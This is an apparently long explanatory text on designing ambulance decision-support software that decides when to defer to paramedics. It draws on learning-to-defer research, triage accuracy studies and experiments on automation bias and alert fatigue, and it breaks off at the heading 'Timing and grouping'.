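The software should defer when this total is lower than both 5p and 1 − p. It is lower than 5p when p is above 0.20 / 4.65, or about 0.04. It is lower than 1 − p when p is below 0.80 / 1.35, or about 0.59. If the cost of asking rises to 0.25, the range for deferring narrows to about 0.09 to 0.44.

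| p | Software's best proposal | Its expected harm | Crew, asking costs 0.05 | Crew, asking costs 0.25 | Should the software defer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Withhold | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.41 | No |
| 0.06 | Withhold | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.42 | Only if asking is cheap |
| 0.20 | Give | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.47 | Yes |
| 0.50 | Give | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.58 | Only if asking is cheap |
| 0.80 | Give | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.68 | No |

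The range is not centred on 50%, because a missed dose is five times as harmful as a needless one. At a p of 0.10, there is a 90% chance that the patient does not need the drug, yet withholding it without asking has an expected harm of 0.50, about twice the 0.24 for asking. The software would make mistakes if it asked whenever its confidence was below, say, 80%, as many designers would have it do. It would not ask at 0.10, when it should, and would ask at 0.70, when its own proposal is better than the crew's decision.

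The harm from asking changes during a call. It might be 0.05 while a paramedic stands beside a stable patient and 0.25 while she holds an airway open. In this example, asking is not worthwhile at any value of p if the harm is above about 0.62. Treating the harm as the same for every p is also a simplification. Waiting for a drug harms only a patient who needs it, so the harm from asking should usually rise with p.

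The 1 and the 5 represent how bad one mistake is compared with the other. That is a medical and ethical judgement, which the medical director should make before the software goes into use. The calculation also assumes that a proposal is carried out unchanged. In practice, a crew may reject it or accept it without checking.

### Learning where people do better

In the example, the crew is equally accurate for every patient. Researchers in learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, try to identify which cases people handle better. They train a model on past cases for which they have the correct answer and an expert's decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual scoring. If the model keeps a case and gets it wrong, the penalty is 1. If it hands the case over, there is a penalty for asking, plus 1 if the expert is wrong. Training reduces the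 total penalty by adjusting both the model's predictions and its choice of cases to hand over.

Pugnana and colleagues point out that most of this research sets no penalty for handing a decision to a human. That might be acceptable for a radiologist who is going to read the image anyway, but in an ambulance it means the software ignores the delay that handing over causes.

CoDoC, from Google DeepMind and Google Research (Google DeepMind, 2023), is the best-known medical example. It left an existing diagnostic model unchanged. It learned from past cases the confidence scores at which clinicians were more likely than the model to be right, and it passed cases with those scores to clinicians. On British breast-screening images, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual double reading, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. For tuberculosis, it reduced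 false alarms with three of the five commercial systems tested. But the tests were hypothetical, using stored images and clinicians' recorded opinions. The setting was also favourable, because a screening image is complete when the reader opens it and can usually wait until the next day.

Handing over the whole decision can waste information the software has. Pugnana and colleagues show this with an example that has four possible answers, one for each combination of two yes-or-no facts. The software has only the first fact and the expert only the second, so each is right half the time. No rule for choosing which of them decides can do better. If the expert supplies the missing fact, the software can combine the two and always be right.

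For the breathless man in the third-floor flat, this means the software asks "Has he taken sildenafil?" rather than "Do you want to give a nitrate?" It can then combine the crew's answer with the blood pressure it already has, instead of leaving the crew to put everything together.

Pugnana and colleagues' method, learning to ask, trains one model without the expert's information and another with it, then limits how often the software may ask for that information. If the limit is 10% of cases, the software asks in the 10% where the answer is predicted to reduce errors most. They tested the method on about 4,400 chest X-rays, with simulated experts based on the readings of at least three physicians per image. Learning to ask did no better than learning to defer when the expert only judged whether the patient was healthy, but its accuracy was up to about 5% higher when the expert gave a probability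 for each of four conditions.

The gain was largest when the software consulted the expert on 90% of the images, and the combination beat the expert alone only when that share was at least 95%. No crew could answer that many requests. Each probability was also the share of several physicians who had reported a condition, which one paramedic cannot supply. The effect of penalising requests during training is more useful for ambulances. With a penalty of 0.2, ordinary learning to defer became about 3% more accurate when the software could consult the expert on only 10–20% of images. Without the penalty, the models had relied too much on the expert.

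Other recent work deals with experts who are busy, absent or wrong. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats experts as a limited resource, so the penalty for another request depends on how many are already waiting. The emergency physician on the radio is a limited resource of this kind, and a paramedic may wait 20 minutes for an answer. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), the group of available experts changes, and each expert has a separate penalty for being consulted. In an ambulance version, the paramedic might be free while a colleague is driving and a physician is out of radio range. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) includes latency among the possible penalties for consulting an expert and aims to reduce the number of expert answers needed for training.

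*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies deferral to individual findings. A concept bottleneck model first estimates findings that a person can understand, such as "wheeze" or "swollen legs", and then predicts the answer from them. It can therefore defer to an expert on one finding and use its own estimates for the rest. The method also allows for experts who get some findings wrong.

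*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) distinguishes asking an expert from adopting the answer. Asking is worthwhile when the expected reduction in error outweighs the burden of asking, and the software may then correct the reply for errors it has learned to expect. Correction makes sense for an estimate, such as a child's weight, if a service's crews consistently guess too low. It is harder to defend for a treatment decision, because the crew would see the software act on something other than their answer.

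### A set of answers with a stated error rate

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a list of answers that contains the right one in, say, 90% of cases. Suppose a service has 99 past patients with breathlessness and a confirmed diagnosis. For each patient, the designers take the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis and subtract it from 1. They then find the 90th lowest of these 99 scores, which might be 0.80. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.20.

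If the model gives fluid on the lungs a 55% probability, pneumonia 30% and asthma 15%, the list contains the first two. When every diagnosis on the list calls for the same next step, the software can propose it, as it can when every possible NEWS2 total leads to the same action. Otherwise it should ask for a finding that would distinguish between them, such as whether the patient has a fever. Pugnana and colleagues cite research on using such lists to improve decisions that people and software make together.

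The 90% figure holds only if new patients resemble the 99 past ones, and it is an average across all patients. Among 1,000 patients, the list could include the right diagnosis for 95% of the 850 who are under 80 but only 62% of the 150 who are older, and the overall figure would still be 90%. The method also treats leaving out a heart attack as no worse than leaving out a harmless virus, so the software still needs the deferral rule to account for how much harm each omission could do.

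### Where the assumptions fail

The deferral rule assumes that the software's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 10 in every 100 patients with a p of 0.10 need the drug. Suppose the software shows 0.03 for a group of patients in which the true figure is 0.10. It withholds the drug without deferring to the crew because it calculates an expected harm of 0.15, but the real figure is 0.50. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and refusals when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An ambulance service could set the lower and upper limits for the drug separately, using past patients' outcomes. In the field, the errors may well tend to be dangerous ones, because software that fills in missing data with normal values will make p too low for some very sick patients.

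Applying the rule also requires knowing the crew's accuracy, which varies widely. *The accuracy of prehospital triage decisions in English trauma networks* (Fuller, Baird and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,757 injured patients in four regions. Of the patients who would benefit from a major trauma centre, crews recognised 46.7%, took them there and called ahead. They correctly did not do this for 94.5% of the others. The first figure, the sensitivity, was 26% in one ambulance service and 67% in another. It was 80.6% for children under 16 and 22.7% for people over 90.

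Training probably explains part of these differences. In *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre*, a Norwegian study, the hospital had no trauma team waiting for 2% of the severely injured patients who arrived with anaesthetist-staffed units, compared with 17% of those who arrived with paramedics. The two groups may have carried different patients, so training may not explain the whole gap.

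The range for deferring depends heavily on the crew's accuracy. If the crew in the drug example had the overall accuracy of the English crews, the range would be about 0.04 to 0.25, less than half as wide as before. With the English crews' accuracy for patients over 90, it would be about 0.06 to 0.19. Deciding on a drug is a different task from choosing a hospital, so these ranges show only how sensitive the rule is to accuracy. But a service that uses one national accuracy figure for its crews could ask them far too often about some patients and too rarely about others.

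Another assumption is that the crew's mistakes are independent of the software's. In the example, the crew misses 10% of the patients who need the drug, whatever p is. But a patient whose monitor readings look normal may also look well to the crew. At a p of 0.05, asking the crew seems slightly better than withholding the drug, with an expected harm of 0.22 compared with 0.25. If the crew misses half of the patients who need the drug but have a p this low, the expected harm of asking rises to 0.32. Withholding the drug without asking would then be better, and the crew's agreement would be falsely reassuring.

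In trauma care, crews and software can miss the same patients. In *Evaluation of Prehospital Undertriage in Relation to Trauma Team Activation*, 15.3% of severely injured patients at 12 German trauma centres arrived without a trauma team waiting. Their median age was 80, compared with 55 for those who had a team, and none had a systolic pressure below 90 mmHg. Software that relied on that common threshold would have missed all of them too. Deferral therefore helps most when the crew has information that the monitor lacks, such as what the patient's daughter told them.

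Finally, the rule depends on new cases resembling past ones. Ontario changed its triage criteria in 2015. According to *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, the new version revised the criteria for vital signs, injuries and type of accident, and in some situations raised the limit on driving time to a trauma centre from 30 minutes to 60. A model trained on older records to identify where crews needed help would have been out of date as soon as the criteria changed.

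Software that keeps learning after its release can adapt, but its decisions about when to hand over limit what it learns. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, human feedback arrives late and only for the cases that the software hands over. If the software never hands over cases where p is 0.02, it gets no feedback showing that crews would have caught some of those patients. Hospital diagnoses could fill the gap if the patient went to hospital and the service can link the diagnosis to its own records.

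### What no probability captures

Some reasons to defer would remain even if p were exactly right, such as limited physical access to the patient. A driver trapped in a car may have only one arm within reach, and the crew then cannot record a 12-lead ECG, however useful it would be. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the need to free someone from a vehicle predicts serious injury, even when it takes only five minutes. The American guideline panel therefore restored this need as a criterion in 2021. Software can include a box for "trapped" and raise its estimate of risk, but the box does not record which treatments the crew can give through a broken window.

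The patient's wishes can change how bad each kind of error is. The American guideline applies only to patients for whom the fullest treatment is appropriate and excludes those with limited goals of care. A dying man who wants to stay at home may regard a needless treatment as worse than a missed one. If the 1 and the 5 in the drug example were swapped, the software would propose the drug only when p was above 0.83, instead of 0.17. The crew learns about the patient's wishes from the patient, the family or a document beside the bed.

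The calculation counts only harm to the patient, but danger on scene affects other people too. In a flat filling with smoke, a crew may have to carry the patient out before doing anything the protocol lists. Waiting for another blood pressure reading would endanger the crew as well as the patient.

Judging how ill a person looks is partly a matter of probability, but the crew can often see signs of illness before they show on the monitor. In injured children, blood pressure falls late, so Newgard and colleagues encourage training in visual signs such as pale, mottled or bluish skin. A paramedic who sees these signs has a reason to act while the blood pressure on the screen is still normal.

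None of these considerations will trigger a deferral based on p, because p may be close to 0 or 1 even when a patient is refusing treatment. The medical director therefore has to list in advance the decisions that always stay with the crew, such as whether to leave someone at home. The crew must also be able to take over any other decision without first giving the software a reason.

### How accurate crew judgement is

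The American guideline formally includes the crew's judgement. Its high-risk criteria cover visible injuries, consciousness and vital signs, and its moderate-risk criteria cover the type of accident and "EMS Judgment" (EMS stands for emergency medical services). Under this heading, it lists factors for the crew to consider, including a low fall with a significant blow to the head in a young child or an older adult, the use of blood thinners, suspected child abuse and late pregnancy. The American College of Surgeons' *2021 Field Triage Guidelines* (2022) say the panel thought these factors important but lacked robust and consistent evidence for them.

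Much of the section is therefore a list that software could store, while the crew weighs the items on it. Newgard and colleagues say that research on this kind of judgement has had mixed results. The panel still felt that judgement plays an important part in triage, though it depends on training and experience.

Crews rely heavily on judgement. Between 2006 and 2008, 47 agencies in the western United States took 213,869 injured patients to hospital, and 41,191 of them met at least one triage criterion. Crews cited judgement as a criterion for 40% of these 41,191 patients and as the only criterion for 21%. After adjustment for the other criteria, the odds of a serious injury were 1.23 times as high when crews cited judgement (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.47). The association was small and varied between sites, but crews found some seriously injured patients who met no other criterion.

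Judgement did better in *How Well Do Ems Providers Predict Intracranial Hemorrhage in Head-Injured Older Adults?* (Hon, Gaona and colleagues, 2019). Californian crews estimated the chance of bleeding in the brain for 673 patients aged 55 or over, 76 of whom had a bleed. They gave a chance of 1% or more to 77.6% of the patients with bleeds, while the standard criteria for vital signs, injuries and type of accident identified 26.3%. But crews were overconfident, since 6.4% of the patients they rated below 1% had a bleed. They also recorded an estimate for only about half of the eligible patients.

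When Hon and colleagues added risk factors such as vomiting, loss of consciousness and the use of blood thinners to the standard criteria, sensitivity rose to 97.4%, but specificity was only 12.9%, compared with 41.5% for the crews. This longer rule missed 2 bleeds, while the crews missed 17, but it produced about 171 more false alarms. It is the better choice if missing a bleed is more than about 11 times as bad as a needless trip to a trauma centre. Many doctors would accept that ratio, though those in a region with one crowded trauma centre might not. Hon and colleagues chose the risk factors using the same patients they tested the rule on, which probably makes the rule look more accurate than it is.

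The English data show a similar trade-off. Fuller and colleagues calculated how triage tools would have performed if crews had followed them exactly. With the discretionary criteria included, three of the tools would have identified 84–87% of the patients who needed a major trauma centre, whereas the crews identified 46.7%. But those three tools would have correctly ruled out only 28–29% of the other patients, compared with 94.5% for the crews. With only its mandatory criteria, the West Midlands tool would have identified 46% of the patients who needed a major trauma centre and ruled out 88% of the rest, so the crews' decisions were about as sensitive and raised fewer false alarms. The crews could consult these tools, so their results reflect judgement combined with a rule.

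Fuller and colleagues consider the crews' low sensitivity consistent with cost-effective care. Fewer than 1% of the patients whom crews did not take to a major trauma centre with a call ahead needed an urgent trauma procedure. Crews may also depart from the rule for reasons that have little to do with how badly hurt the patient is. In *The role of emergency medical service providers in the decision-making process*, Dutch crews followed the criteria for the highest-level trauma centre for 72% of eligible adults in one region and 42% in another, where the distance to the centre influenced the decision.

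The case for a fixed rule is strongest for older people who fall. *The Norwegian national trauma registry* records 254 severely injured patients in 2023 who had no trauma team waiting at the first hospital. Of these, 38 died, 37 of them after a low-energy fall, though some would have died whatever the hospital did. *Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan* tested a change to the criteria at one regional centre. The existing criteria missed 44 of 384 severely injured patients. If the "patient factors" on the list were enough alone to call out a trauma team, the criteria would miss only 11, but there would be 223 more false alarms, or about seven for each additional patient found. When an 80-year-old has fallen and hit her head but seems well, normal readings are a poor reason for software to defer, because they are likely to reassure the crew too. The software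 should first apply the rule for her age and injury, then ask the crew for reasons not to follow it.

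## How clinicians use and misuse the advice

In the drug example, asking the crew about a patient with a p of 0.10 cut the expected harm from 0.50 to 0.24. That reduction depends on the crew making up its own mind. Suppose the screen shows "drug probably not needed" beside the question, and the crew always agrees. The patient then gets the software's decision after a delay, and the expected harm is 0.55, slightly more than the 0.50 without the question.

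People can also ignore advice that is right. This is called disuse, the opposite of automation bias. Researchers have measured both, but mostly among hospital staff, students and dispatchers, so the results apply only loosely to an ambulance crew treating a patient at home.

### Following advice that is wrong

The clearest measurement of automation bias comes from prescribing. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 Australian medical students nine invented patients and a list of drugs to prescribe for each, including one that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the prescribing program gave no alerts. For another three, it correctly warned about the dangerous drug. For the remaining three, it gave no warning about the dangerous drug but warned about a safe one.

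The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but had occasionally been incorrect, and that they should always check the drug reference built into the program.

| Share of scenarios in which students | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Left out a safe drug because of a false alert, or with no alert | 7% | 5% | 64% |

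The students did much worse with wrong alerts than with none. If they had ignored the alerts and used the reference, they should have done about as well as they did without alerts, so the extra mistakes came from relying on the program. Most of them apparently assumed that a drug was safe if the program gave no warning. An ambulance crew could make the same mistake if software fills in a missing temperature with a normal value and shows a low NEWS2 score.

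These figures also give a rough idea of how reliable alerts need to be. If the students' behaviour stayed the same, alerts that were correct in more than about 41% of scenarios would reduce the number of dangerous drugs missed. But alerts would have to be correct in more than about 96% to avoid increasing the number of safe drugs left out. So before an ambulance service could judge whether an alert was good enough, it would have to decide whether giving a harmful treatment or withholding a needed one is worse.

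Neither longer drug lists nor an interruption to calculate a dose made a significant difference to the students' errors. But one interruption at a desk does little to reproduce the pressure of an emergency call, so crews under pressure could still be more prone to the problem. The students also had little experience. Only seven had been trained to use a prescribing program, and more than half rated their own knowledge of medicines as fair.

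Experience does not reliably protect clinicians from wrong advice, though experienced clinicians might check it more carefully. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* cites a study in which wrong advice from software made clinicians less accurate at choosing antidepressants than they were without advice.

Advice can also give people a bias they did not have before. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send medical help or, if they thought he might turn violent, call the police. The researchers assigned the man's race and religion at random, so one participant might read about a white man and another the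 same story about a Black man.

Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-clinicians treated the men differently by race or religion. Some participants received advice from a language model that the researchers had deliberately trained to recommend the police more often for Black and Muslim men. Among clinicians given this advice as an instruction, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.25). They were 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention (1.01 to 2.21). Non-clinicians given the same instructions shifted by similar amounts.

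A crew would find this kind of error very hard to notice, because each recommendation seems plausible on its own and the pattern appears only when someone compares many patients. The same is true of the pulse oximeter's error on darker skin, which could lead a crew that treats everyone alike to give oxygen less often to Black patients who need it.

### Ignoring advice that is right

A trial in Copenhagen's emergency control room produced the opposite result. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that analysed emergency calls and estimated every second the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest. The dispatchers were nurses or paramedics. When the estimate passed a threshold, the trial's computer randomly showed the dispatcher an alert or hid it.

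The software detected more arrests than dispatchers did, but dispatchers barely improved when they saw its alerts. Across all 169,049 calls that it processed, the software detected 85.0% of arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%. Of the randomised calls, 654 involved a confirmed arrest and met the trial's other conditions. In those calls, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of arrests when they saw an alert and 90.5% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.15). They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the alert appeared about 20 seconds before they recognised it.

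Dispatchers failed to recognise 22 arrests even though an alert was on the screen. They had some reason to doubt the alerts, since about 82% were false. If they had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances on lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional arrest. This would have increased such dispatches by only 2.7%, which a service might well accept to find more arrests. However, a dispatcher handling one call does not see this trade-off.

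*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool did not explain its predictions. An explanation, such as a list of the words that had raised the estimate, might have persuaded some dispatchers. But explanations can also persuade people when the advice is wrong, and experiments have had mixed results on whether they reduce or increase unjustified trust.

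The trial leaves open whether alerts help. Blomberg and colleagues planned it to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so alerts could have added at most 9.5 points. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. The same dispatchers also worked both with and without alerts, and may have learned from the alerts they saw.

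The trial also could not measure the kind of automation bias that affected the medical students, because it compared only calls in which the software identified a possible arrest. The software missed 15% of arrests, and the trial does not show whether dispatchers who were used to alerts became less likely to suspect an arrest when no alert appeared.

### Recommendation or information

Some researchers hope to avoid both problems by leaving out the recommendation. The software collects the findings, highlights the abnormal ones and leaves the conclusion to the clinician, who may then think harder and keep more control over the decision.

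*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches with 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other hospital clinicians from six American health systems. In 12 cases based on real patients, each participant decided whether an injured child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. The researchers chose cases in which at least one of these decisions was difficult.

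The participants listened to a spoken report that lasted about 90 seconds and had another 30 seconds afterwards to finish answering. In three cases they had no support. In another three, a display added each finding as they heard it and marked the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display also showed a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment once the report had ended. The researchers simulated the software to control its accuracy and made 3 of each participant's 12 recommendations wrong. After excluding one person who had technical problems, they had 816 decisions.

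The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with information and a recommendation as with no support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). They were 1.26 times as high with information alone, but the interval runs from 0.79 to 1.98, so that display may have made no difference. Neither display slowed the participants down.

Mastrianni and colleagues compared the recommendation and information displays directly, but the result was too uncertain to show that one is better than the other (odds ratio 1.44, interval 0.96 to 2.14).

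Another reason for caution is that participants chose about half of their first answers before hearing the physical examination findings and settled most of their final answers before the report ended.

| Support | Correct, if settled during the report | Correct, if settled after the report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 55% |
| Information | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendation | 64% | 68% |

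The two displays showed the same things until the report ended. Even so, answers that participants settled during the report were correct 64% of the time in cases with a recommendation and 55% in cases with information alone. The recommendation had not yet appeared, so it cannot have improved these answers. It can explain a little of the gap, because wrong answers that participants corrected afterwards were no longer counted as settled during the report, but there were too few of these corrections to explain it all. Participants may have listened more carefully when they expected a recommendation, or the gap may have been partly chance. Either way, the odds ratio of 1.80 probably overstates how much the recommendations themselves helped.

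Information can also mislead, because someone has to choose which findings to display and highlight. Participants worried about bias in the recommendations, but few had concerns about the information, which one called "pretty objective". The display in this experiment left out anything the team had not yet measured, so it would have looked reassuring for a child with three normal readings and two missing ones. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that showing what is missing might prompt clinicians to consider whether to wait for it.

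A flag, such as "risk of violence", falls between information and a recommendation. In the crisis-line experiment, Adam and colleagues gave some participants the model's advice as a flag and others as an instruction to call for police help. When the model was biased, the instruction multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.82 (95% confidence interval 1.81 to 4.40). A flag had no detectable effect (odds ratio 0.87, 0.57 to 1.33), and the clinicians' decisions no longer differed significantly by race or religion.

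Good advice also had less effect when it was given as a flag. When the model was unbiased, an instruction multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.74, but a flag multiplied them by only 1.57. Clinicians seem to have discounted the biased flags more than the unbiased ones, possibly because the biased model suggested the police so often. The other participants largely ignored both kinds of flag. A service that replaces instructions with flags should expect fewer errors from bad advice but less benefit from good advice.

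The crisis-line experiment has other limits. It had no correct answers, so it measured how much the advice influenced people, not whether they decided well. The instructions and flags also differed in more than wording, because participants given instructions got one for every call, while those given flags saw nothing when the model detected no risk. Participants read the summaries without a patient in front of them.

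Guided treatment paths, by contrast, tell the crew what to check and leave most of the interpretation to them. In the Swedish study by Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues, the ten-point rise in recorded assessment steps came as soon as the station introduced the system and did not fade over the next three months. In an earlier simulation, crews using the same system followed 80% of the guidelines, compared with 60% for crews using paper guidelines. The gain in real use was therefore about half as large, although the two studies measured slightly different things. Crews using the system also took longer on scene in the simulation, but not significantly longer in real use.

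This is the only one of these experiments that took place on ambulance calls, and it supports using software to remind crews what to examine. It doesn't show that crews judged the findings independently, because a crew can complete every step on the screen and still accept the first diagnosis the system lists.

### Mistakes corrected and mistakes added

Advice is useful if it corrects more decisions than it spoils. In the University at Buffalo study that Goldbaum describes, a language model shortened the transcripts of 133 calls about injured children by about 80% and recommended how large a trauma team the hospital should prepare. Staff who had made a wrong decision had three times the odds of correcting it after they saw the model's output.

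Tripling the odds that staff correct a mistake less than triples the number of mistakes they correct. If staff would have corrected 10% of their mistakes anyway, the odds are 1 to 9, and tripling them gives 3 to 9, or 25%. If 20 of 100 decisions were wrong, staff would correct five of them with the model's output, instead of two. But if they also abandoned 4 of the 80 right decisions because of it, they would end up with one more wrong decision than without it.

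These numbers are invented, and staff may have abandoned far fewer right decisions, but Goldbaum does not report how often the output changed right decisions to wrong ones. Peter Kim, who leads the research, says that clinicians make better decisions when they see the model's recommendation alongside their own thinking, but the tripled odds alone do not establish that.

Mastrianni and colleagues found that when a correct recommendation appeared, participants changed 15 wrong answers to right ones but kept another 51 wrong answers. They accepted fewer than a quarter of the corrections. This is another case of disuse, among clinicians who had good reason to trust their own training.

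The wrong recommendations did little damage. They were paired with 102 decisions, but in 31 of these the participant moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. In the other 71, participants kept 29 right answers, changed only 2 from right to wrong, and changed 1 from wrong to right. Across all the cases with recommendations, whether the recommendation was correct had no detectable effect on the accuracy of the decisions.

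Mastrianni and colleagues think a recommendation that conflicts with a clinician's first impression helps by making them stop and reconsider. That would explain why even a wrong recommendation might do little harm. But the same figures would also be likely if most participants had paid little attention to the recommendations, and 12 of the 35 said they ignored them.

The small number of harmful changes does not rule out automation bias. Most participants had already committed to a decision when they received the advice, and earlier experiments found that people are then less likely to accept advice, good or bad. The participants were also experts trained to make this kind of decision, and the researchers had warned them that the system could make mistakes.

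A better test of automation bias uses decisions that participants had not yet made when the wrong advice appeared. There were only 12 of these, excluding one that the participant never made, and 6 of the 12 answers were wrong. Twelve decisions are far too few to tell whether the advice caused the errors.

The warning was probably not the main protection, because the medical students who missed so many dangerous drugs had received one too. The students were less expert, but their task also differed in a way that matters for ambulance crews. When the prescribing program failed to flag a danger, the students had no recommendation to question. The trauma display always made a definite recommendation once the report had ended, and an expert could compare it with her own view.

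### What clinicians say about advice

Before designing their display, Mastrianni and colleagues asked physicians at one children's hospital what they would want from such a system. Of the 19 who replied, 17 wanted it to recommend treatments, and 15 wanted the probability that the patient would need the treatment. Only three wanted details of how well the model performed, and three wanted to know how it was developed.

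The participants in the later experiment were less enthusiastic about recommendations once they had used them. Eighteen said they had taken them into account. Some of those who ignored the recommendations did so because nobody had told them how the system had been trained, a kind of detail that few physicians in the survey had asked for. Trauma leaders have no time to read such details during an emergency, but a service could cover them in staff training.

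Clinicians also differed in how they reacted when the system disagreed with them. One emergency physician valued disagreement even when the system might be wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". A surgeon found it "discomfiting" and said it led to second-guessing. A surgical trainee expected to be more afraid of going against the software in a real emergency, because the trainee would assume its makers had trained it on the best standard.

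Several participants feared that rejecting a recommendation could count against them in court, especially if the patient's record included the recommendation. If crews expect to be blamed for rejecting advice but not for following it, they have a reason to follow advice they doubt. None of these experiments measured this effect. Participants in an online study do not risk a lawsuit, whereas paramedics told Bai and colleagues that acting without a physician's approval could bring a reprimand.

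Crews can also avoid the advice altogether, as they mostly did with the computerised tool for older people who had fallen. Laboratory experiments miss this form of disuse because the participants have to look at the screen. An ambulance service could therefore buy software that performed well in every experiment described here and find that crews don't use it.

### When a recommendation helps

The evidence suggests that software recommendations can challenge a clinician's hasty first impression, as supporters argue, but can also replace the clinician's judgement, as critics argue. Which of these happens appears to depend largely on whether the clinician or the software reaches a conclusion first.

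Mastrianni and colleagues cite two experiments in which people with less time tended to stay with whichever answer came first. In one, participants saw a prediction at the start of a task, and those with less time were less likely to move away from it when it was wrong. In the other, participants answered before seeing advice, and those with less time were less likely to change their answer. The participants were not experts, and their tasks included predicting students' performance, so the effect may be weaker in trained crews. But it would explain why the trauma clinicians rejected most of the advice, good and bad, that arrived after they had answered.

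The software's recommendation is most likely to help a crew that already has an opinion, particularly if it corrects a mistake that crews are known to make. If a crew is inclined to leave an 80-year-old woman at home after she has fallen and hit her head, a recommendation to take her to a trauma centre gives them a reason to examine her again.

The critics' case is stronger when the software reassures the crew. A message that the same woman does not need hospital would confirm what the crew already thinks and give them less reason to keep looking. The crew would also find it hard to check on scene, because they cannot see a bleed in the brain. The danger is greater still if the software makes the same mistake for a whole group of patients, or if a junior crew member believes that its advice must be better than their own judgement.

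Software still shouldn't recommend caution whenever it can. The Copenhagen dispatchers received about four false alerts for every true one, and the alerts barely changed what they did. Each unnecessary recommendation to take someone to hospital also makes crews more likely to ignore the next one.

Mastrianni and colleagues cite another experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, and with similar accuracy, when they received advice before making their own decision. This could justify an immediate recommendation when seconds matter and the software is known to be reliable, as with a defibrillator.

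When the software defers because the crew is likely to decide better, it should withhold its own estimate until they have answered. Suppose it has calculated a 0.10 probability that the patient needs the drug. The message "drug probably not needed" would be true, but it would push the crew towards the same proposal that the software was right not to make on its own. The crew should first see the blood pressure, what history is missing and the question that would settle the matter. Showing the estimate after they answer can still help them catch a mistake without shaping their first impression.

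## Building the request to the crew

A designer has to settle seven things about any request for a fact or a decision: what triggers it, when it appears, what it contains, how it reaches the crew, which answers it accepts, what happens if nobody answers, and what the software records. One bad choice can make the request useless, even if the others are good. The question about sildenafil is worth asking before the crew gives the breathless man a nitrate, but it won't help if it appears while both paramedics are carrying him downstairs and disappears after ten seconds.

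### Choosing the trigger

The simplest trigger is an event, such as a sensor dropping out or a value expiring. It is easy to program and misses nothing, but it could cause many interruptions, as hospital monitors do. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish emergency departments over two months. That is one every 30 seconds at the two larger hospitals and one every two minutes at the rural one. About 85% were technical alarms, which sound when the monitor can't read a vital sign, for example because an electrode has come loose. A typical monitor at the larger hospitals produced more than 80 of these technical alarms a day.

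Staff confirmed the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds. The median for less severe clinical alarms was 132 seconds, and a quarter took almost 15 minutes or longer. These alarms stop by themselves if the vital sign returns to normal, which may explain part of the delay. Responses to them also slowed more as the total number of alarms rose. Their response time rose by one second for about every five extra alarms an hour, compared with every 128 for the most severe alarms.

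Staff can still value a noisy device. In a survey reported in *Correlations between monitor alarm workload and overall workload in Swedish emergency departments*, 18% of responses reported disturbance from the monitors, while 68% described them as helpful at that moment. The figures would differ in ambulances, where a crew usually has one patient but the patient and the equipment move more.

A better rule is for the software to ask the crew for missing information only if the answer could change the next step and asking is likely to do less harm than going without it. Under this rule, a loose ECG electrode would not prompt a question while the crew is treating low blood sugar, though the monitor's own alarm may still sound.

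IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical electrical equipment, contains a useful test for any trigger. According to its guidance, which Har-El's *General guidance* reproduces, an alarm system should make the operator more likely to notice a condition and respond correctly than if there were no alarm. The guidance also cautions against too many signals from false positives. A designer can apply the test by comparing crews who receive a request with crews who don't.

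EMRTS's *Algorithmic Assist* describes a control room in Wales where two experienced staff monitor every emergency call in the country for the few patients who need a specialist critical-care team. Fewer than 1% of calls lead to a team being sent. Earlier attempts to flag these calls automatically failed, often because they produced too many false alerts.

The project page gives no error rates, but when few calls need a team, even a fairly accurate flag is likely to produce many false alerts. If 5 calls in 1,000 need a team, a flag that catches 4 of them and wrongly marks 5% of the other calls produces about 50 false alerts. A researcher observed the Welsh staff for more than 50 hours and then tested prototypes with clinicians. Whether the prototypes helped depended on their timing, presentation and how much staff trusted them.

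### Timing and grouping

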